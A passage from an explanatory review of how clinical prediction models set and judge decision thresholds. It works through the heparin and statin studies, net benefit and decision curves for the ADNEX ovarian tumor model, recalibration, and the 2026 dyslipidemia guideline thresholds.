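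Researchers can also infer thresholds from hypothetical cases. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, showed 200 clinicians descriptions of patients whose probability of disease was varied at random, and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. American physicians began testing for influenza at a probability of 4.5%, and Swiss physicians at 32%. The researchers suggest that differences between the health systems may explain such gaps. The results for deep vein thrombosis and urinary tract infection were hard to interpret, perhaps because the scenarios were poorly worded.

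The 2026 textbook by Luc Smits and colleagues lists three methods for choosing a threshold: a semi-quantitative Delphi consultation, minimizing expected total costs (the approach worked through above), and decision modeling. In a Delphi consultation, experts give their judgments separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. A decision model represents everything that may happen to patients after the decision, and can include money and quality of life.

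Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, compared a decision model with other ways of setting a risk threshold. Hospital patients can develop dangerous blood clots. Heparin prevents some of them but can cause bleeding, and guidelines recommend it only for patients at "high risk", without defining that as a number. The team used records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals and a survey of 214 physicians to derive six thresholds and estimate how many clots and major bleeds would result from each.

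| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Patients at high risk | Clots and major bleeds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' stated limit | 5.4% | 3% | 17.4 |
| Usual threshold of an older point score | 1.5% | 19% | 16.3 |
| Physicians' actual prescribing | 1.25% | 26% | 16.0 |
| Decision model, including money | 1.0% | 30% | 15.9 |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% | 15.7 |
| Decision model, ignoring money | 0.3% | 100% | 15.1 |

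Lower thresholds always led to fewer events in total, so on health grounds alone the hospitals would give heparin to every patient who was not at high risk of bleeding. The 1.0% threshold comes from a willingness to pay $100,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health or its equivalent), and no one can tell from patient records whether that is the right amount.

The Youden index gave a threshold very close to the cost-effective one, but this was a coincidence. About 1.0% of the patients had a clot, and the Youden threshold was near that prevalence, as expected from Smits's proof. If heparin became much more expensive, the cost-effective threshold would rise without any change in the Youden threshold.

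The physicians' answers suggest that surveys may not capture the thresholds physicians use in practice. The median physician would treat at most 50 patients to prevent one clot. Mittman and colleagues convert this to a threshold of 5.4%, although dividing 1/50 by their figure of 46% for heparin's effectiveness gives 4.3%. Both are several times the 1.25% that they inferred from prescribing. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) cites earlier evidence that clinicians' intuitive thresholds differ from the ones they act on.

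### Learning the threshold from past decisions

If doctors' actions are more informative than their survey answers, researchers could estimate the threshold from treatment records instead. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) did this for statins, which lower cholesterol, in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*. They argue that doctors' decisions already reflect harms, benefits, costs, patients' preferences and limits on resources, so nobody has to measure each one.

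They studied 4,705 Stanford patients who had a cholesterol test between 2009 and 2013 and no history of atherosclerotic disease or diabetes. They calculated each patient's 10-year risk of atherosclerotic disease with the pooled cohort equations, an American prediction model published in 2013, and checked whether a doctor had prescribed a statin within 180 days. Then they fitted a curve for the probability of treatment at each level of risk.

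The curve reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%. Patel and colleagues interpret this risk as the point where doctors were indifferent between treating and not treating. They also calculated where the curve crossed 22.2%, the share of all patients who received a statin, which gave a threshold of 3.6%. They acknowledge that this second threshold has no basis in decision theory. A different curve, which fitted slightly less well, gave thresholds of 20.7% and 5.9%.

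The two thresholds calculated from the same records differ more than sixfold, and each has outside support. The 23.0% threshold is close to the 20% that guidelines use for high risk, and the 3.6% threshold falls within a range of 3% to 4% from a cost-effectiveness analysis. An analyst would need other grounds for choosing between them.

A hospital that plans to introduce a model with a threshold of 7.5% can use past decisions to find out how far this threshold is from its doctors' current practice, even if they have never used the model. It can also check whether prescribing changes afterwards. At Stanford, prescribing hardly changed. Among 23,291 patients tested after the equations came out, the two thresholds were 23.7% and 3.9%.

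But past decisions were not necessarily right. Patel and colleagues warn that doctors may not know the latest evidence or may treat some groups unfairly, and that a hospital could make these problems permanent by adopting the learned threshold. In the heparin study, for example, hospitals gave preventive drugs to 61% of patients, although only 26% had a risk above the 1.25% threshold inferred from the hospitals' prescribing. Mittman and colleagues consider overuse a problem to correct.

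Patel and colleagues suggest comparing learned thresholds between groups of patients to look for unequal treatment. This also requires a calibrated model. If the model underestimates risk in one group, doctors will seem to treat that group at a lower threshold even if they treat patients with the same actual risk alike.

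## Judging a model when thresholds differ

The third myth is that the threshold is part of the model, like a coefficient in its formula. Wynants and colleagues object that one model can serve several decisions and health systems, where misclassification does different amounts of harm. Some hospitals use ADNEX to decide on surgery and others to decide on referral, and long waiting lists make false positives more harmful in some countries. The sensible threshold varies while the formula stays the same, so a researcher who reports sensitivity at only one threshold has evaluated only one way of using the model.

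Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues recommend evaluating a model either without a threshold, through its AUC and calibration, or over a range of reasonable thresholds. Evaluation without a threshold cannot show whether a clinic should use the model. As Van Calster and colleagues note, no AUC is high enough to make a model "useful", because the AUC ignores the consequences of misclassification.

### Net benefit and decision curves

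Net benefit does take account of costs. For n patients and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The weight t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive, which follows from the threshold formula. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, and at 50% it is 1. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a gain of 0.01 is worth as much as finding one more cancer per 100 women without any extra unneeded operations.

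Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of P − (1 − P) × t/(1 − t), where P is the prevalence and t is the risk threshold. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than both of these.

A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds. Wynants and colleagues include one for ADNEX in a supplement, and their published sensitivities and specificities give approximate points on it:

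| Risk threshold | Net benefit of ADNEX | Net benefit of operating on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 31% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 41% | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.18 |

ADNEX does best in every row. Its lead is small at the 6% threshold, where unnecessary operations carry little weight and operating on everyone is nearly as good. The figures fall from row to row because each false positive weighs more at a higher threshold, so the decline does not mean ADNEX works worse there. A doctor whose threshold is 10% should compare the policies only within that row.

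### ADNEX in 894 women

Van Calster and colleagues calculated the net benefit of ADNEX in the later group of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. The decision was whether to perform advanced rather than conservative surgery. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives, so the net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have produced 434 true positives and 460 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.43.

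The unrounded difference of 0.014 is equivalent to 13 fewer unneeded operations per 100 women, though the number itself looks negligible. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, using ADNEX spared 296 women with benign tumors the bigger operation but missed 20 malignant tumors. If each missed tumor is as bad as 9 unneeded operations, the 20 missed tumors offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided. That leaves 116, or about 13 per 100 women.

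*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simpler way to understand such results. A model beats treating no one if the share of patients with the disease, among those whose predicted risk is above the threshold, is higher than the threshold. It beats treating everyone if the share among those below the threshold is lower than the threshold. In the ADNEX data, 72% of the women above the 10% threshold had a malignant tumor, as did 6% of the women below it, so the model meets both conditions. The 6% is closer to the threshold, with a confidence interval from about 4% to 9%.

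The second test works because the two policies differ only in how they treat the women below the threshold. Operating on them as well is worthwhile only if enough of them have cancer. The 2019 paper's costs justify surgery from a risk of 6%. About 9% of the women with a predicted risk below 31% had a malignant tumor, so a threshold of 31% did worse than operating on everyone.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

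*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* assesses 32 measures by two criteria. The first is whether a measure is "proper", meaning that no model can be expected to score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second is whether it measures either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions, properly accounting for the consequences of misclassification. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score meets neither.

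All eleven classification measures, including accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly), sensitivity and specificity, fail the first criterion at most of the clinically relevant thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate the problem by recalibrating ADNEX, which had underestimated risk among the 894 women. The table shows the results at a threshold of 10%, with counts calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

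| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Missed malignant tumors | 20 | 7 |
| False positives | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The predictions improved according to the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, but accuracy and F1 got worse. Recalibration raised most women's predicted risks, so using the 10% threshold detected 13 more malignant tumors but also produced 105 more false positives. Accuracy fell because it gives both errors the same weight. At a 10% threshold, detecting 13 more tumors justifies up to 117 more false positives, so recalibration was slightly beneficial.

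F1 combines the positive predictive value and sensitivity, and equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. It gives false positives and false negatives the same weight and ignores true negatives, the women correctly spared an operation. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (2025) describes a cancer detection scenario in which F1 favored a more specific test although missed cancers could be fatal. Adjusting the weights did not solve the problem, because a small change in prevalence could again put the tests in the wrong order.

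The guidance calls four things essential to report:

- the AUC;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risks;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition.

Van Calster and colleagues say researchers may report sensitivity and specificity if they report both, and may report the two predictive values on the same condition. They reject the net reclassification improvement, which rewards a new model for moving diseased patients into higher risk groups and other patients into lower ones. Wynants and colleagues had already warned that this measure depends on the thresholds between the groups and can favor miscalibrated models.

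Hoessly notes that TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction studies, originally covered net benefit only implicitly, but newer versions such as TRIPOD+AI (2024) mention or recommend it explicitly. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, by Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), advises researchers to talk to clinicians and patients and choose thresholds before the analysis. Riley and colleagues expect this to produce a range of thresholds in many cases, because one threshold is unlikely to suit every setting and person.

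### When the predicted risks are wrong

The reply to the third myth is weakest when a model is miscalibrated. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge in a box on health economics that the threshold depends on costs alone only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Otherwise, the best threshold also depends on the prevalence and on the model's sensitivity and specificity at each candidate threshold. Two models used for the same decision in the same patients may then need different thresholds, so in this sense the threshold is part of the model.

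Among the 894 women, the actual odds of malignancy were on average about 2.2 times the odds that ADNEX predicted. A predicted risk of 10% therefore meant an actual risk of about 20%, and a doctor who wanted to intervene at an actual risk of 10% should have acted at a predicted risk of about 5%. Van Calster and colleagues also found that, if a missed tumor counted as 9 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold with the lowest expected harm in these data was 6% rather than 10%.

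A hospital in this position can lower the threshold or recalibrate the model. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX with a logistic regression that shifts and stretches the predicted risks but keeps the women in the same order. Each threshold on the old scale therefore has a counterpart on the new scale that selects the same women. As a result, the lowest possible cost was the same before and after recalibration, but the threshold that achieved it moved from 6% to 15%.

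In theory the second figure should have been 10%, so the cheapest threshold in a sample of this size is not a precise guide. The total costs for the 894 women, in units of one unneeded advanced operation, were:

- 460 with advanced surgery for everyone;
- 344 with the original model at 10%;
- 332 with the recalibrated model at 10%;
- about 317 with the original model at 6%.

Lowering the threshold seems to do better than recalibrating, but 6% was chosen because it did best in these same women, so some of its advantage is probably luck. The case for recalibration is stronger on other grounds. It corrects the risks for every threshold in the 5% to 40% range that clinicians consider reasonable, whereas a new threshold corrects only one decision. It also corrects the risks that patients are told. With the original model, a woman whose actual risk was about 20% would be told 10%, whatever threshold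 the hospital used.

In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) propose adding a second line to the decision curve, showing the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve at each threshold. For ADNEX at 10%, the maximum is 0.446 and the actual net benefit is 0.443, so miscalibration did little harm at that threshold, though it can do more elsewhere. Hoessly explains that underestimating risk is most dangerous at low thresholds, because patients who need treatment fall below the threshold and the model may do worse than treating everyone. Overestimating risk is most dangerous at high thresholds, where the model may do worse than treating no one.

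### Statin guidelines

American guidelines on statins changed the model and the threshold together. In 2013 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the threshold for preventive treatment, recommending statins from a 10-year risk of 7.5%, calculated with the pooled cohort equations. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force later raised the threshold. Wynants and colleagues cite these changes as evidence that even widely accepted thresholds do not last. They add that, according to then-recent analyses of harms and benefits, the threshold in use in 2019 was still too low.

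The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, dated March 13, adopted a newer model called PREVENT. Khan and Eaton summarize its thresholds for 10-year risk in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Doctors should consider a statin from 3%, recommend one from 5%, and recommend high-intensity treatment from 10%. Using one model with a different threshold for each decision broadly fits the reply to the third myth.

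Most of the drop from 7.5% to 5% reflects the change of model rather than a move toward earlier treatment. According to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, the old equations overestimate today's risks by 40% to 80%, so an old risk of 7.5% would be an actual risk of about 4% to 5%. In the cohort analyzed in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, fewer participants were also above the new 5% threshold (50.4%) than above the old 7.5% threshold (55.2%).

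Sources disagree about which old threshold the new 3% replaces. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) equates it with 7.5%, while the guideline's pocket version, Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), pairs it with 5%. The pocket version is almost certainly right, because it lists PREVENT risks as 40% to 50% lower than the old ones. An old risk of 5% therefore corresponds to 2.5% to 3% under PREVENT, and 7.5% to about 4%.

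Guideline Central lists two reasons for choosing 3%, besides the lower estimates. The first is that about as many adults qualify for considering a statin as under the old 5% threshold. This keeps the workload stable, but it carries over whatever was wrong with the old threshold. The second is that in randomized trials, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at 10-year event rates of 3% or higher. Only the second reason concerns the consequences for patients, and only it would justify using the same threshold with another well-calibrated model. It also conflicts with the 2019 remark that the threshold was too low. That disagreement is about the effects of statins, so validating the models more thoroughly will not settle it.

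Researchers also dispute whether PREVENT is well calibrated for this decision. In a large American cohort, *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PREVENT underestimated risk among people not taking statins and that the old equations came closer to the observed risk. Someone deciding whether to start a statin needs to know their risk without one. If PREVENT underestimates that risk, the 3% from the trials corresponds to a PREVENT risk below 3%.

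More people now qualify for statins mainly because of a new criterion, a 30-year risk of at least 10%, rather than the 10-year thresholds. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* describes a study that estimated an increase of nearly 25 million eligible adults. Of these, 16 million are aged 30 to 59 and meet the new criterion although their 10-year risk is below 3%.

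### One score for many thresholds

In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) show the problem with choosing one model for several decisions by its average net benefit over the relevant thresholds. Net benefit sets the value of a true positive at 1 at every threshold, so an average assumes that every patient who needs treatment benefits equally from it. In their hypothetical example, treatment hardly matters for patients with a threshold of 10% but is a matter of life and death for those with a threshold of 11%, yet a plain average would give both groups the same weight.

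Millard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing decision curves with cost curves, which plot the expected loss from errors. They concentrate on the Brier curve, which sets the cost of a missed case at 2(1 − t) and the cost of a false positive at 2t, where t is the threshold. At any single threshold, both methods rank the same model higher, but they can disagree when results are combined across thresholds. Suppose model A's net benefit is 0.010 higher than model B's at a threshold of 40% and 0.008 lower at 10%. Adding these differences puts A ahead. The Brier costs multiply them by 1.2 and 1.8, so A gains 0.012 and loses 0.014, which puts B ahead. Millard and colleagues find that neither set of costs is right in general and advise deriving the costs from the decisions in question.

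Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues turn this advice into a measure, the continuous net benefit, which weights each threshold by its importance. If B is the benefit of a true positive and H is the harm of a false positive, the importance is 1/(1/B + 1/H), which depends mostly on the smaller of the two. For example, a benefit of 10 and a harm of 0.5 give an importance of 0.48. Doubling the benefit raises it only to 0.49, while doubling the harm raises it to 0.91.

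Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues tried the measure on cardiovascular models built with data from the Framingham Heart Study. After discussion with a clinician, they gave weight mainly to thresholds between 5% and 10% for lifestyle advice and monitoring. The full model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, and a model with fewer predictors scored 7.3. A version of the full model that showed only "high" or "low" risk scored 8.2, so the information lost by grouping, the subject of the first myth, made very little difference in this narrow range. An unweighted average ranked the models in the same order. When they used only the 10% threshold for statins, the full model again came first, tied with its high-or-low version.

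The elaborate measure therefore changed no important conclusion in its own examples, though it might if two models' decision curves crossed. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues advise against ever using it in place of a decision curve and consider it meaningless if nobody can at least roughly estimate the weights.
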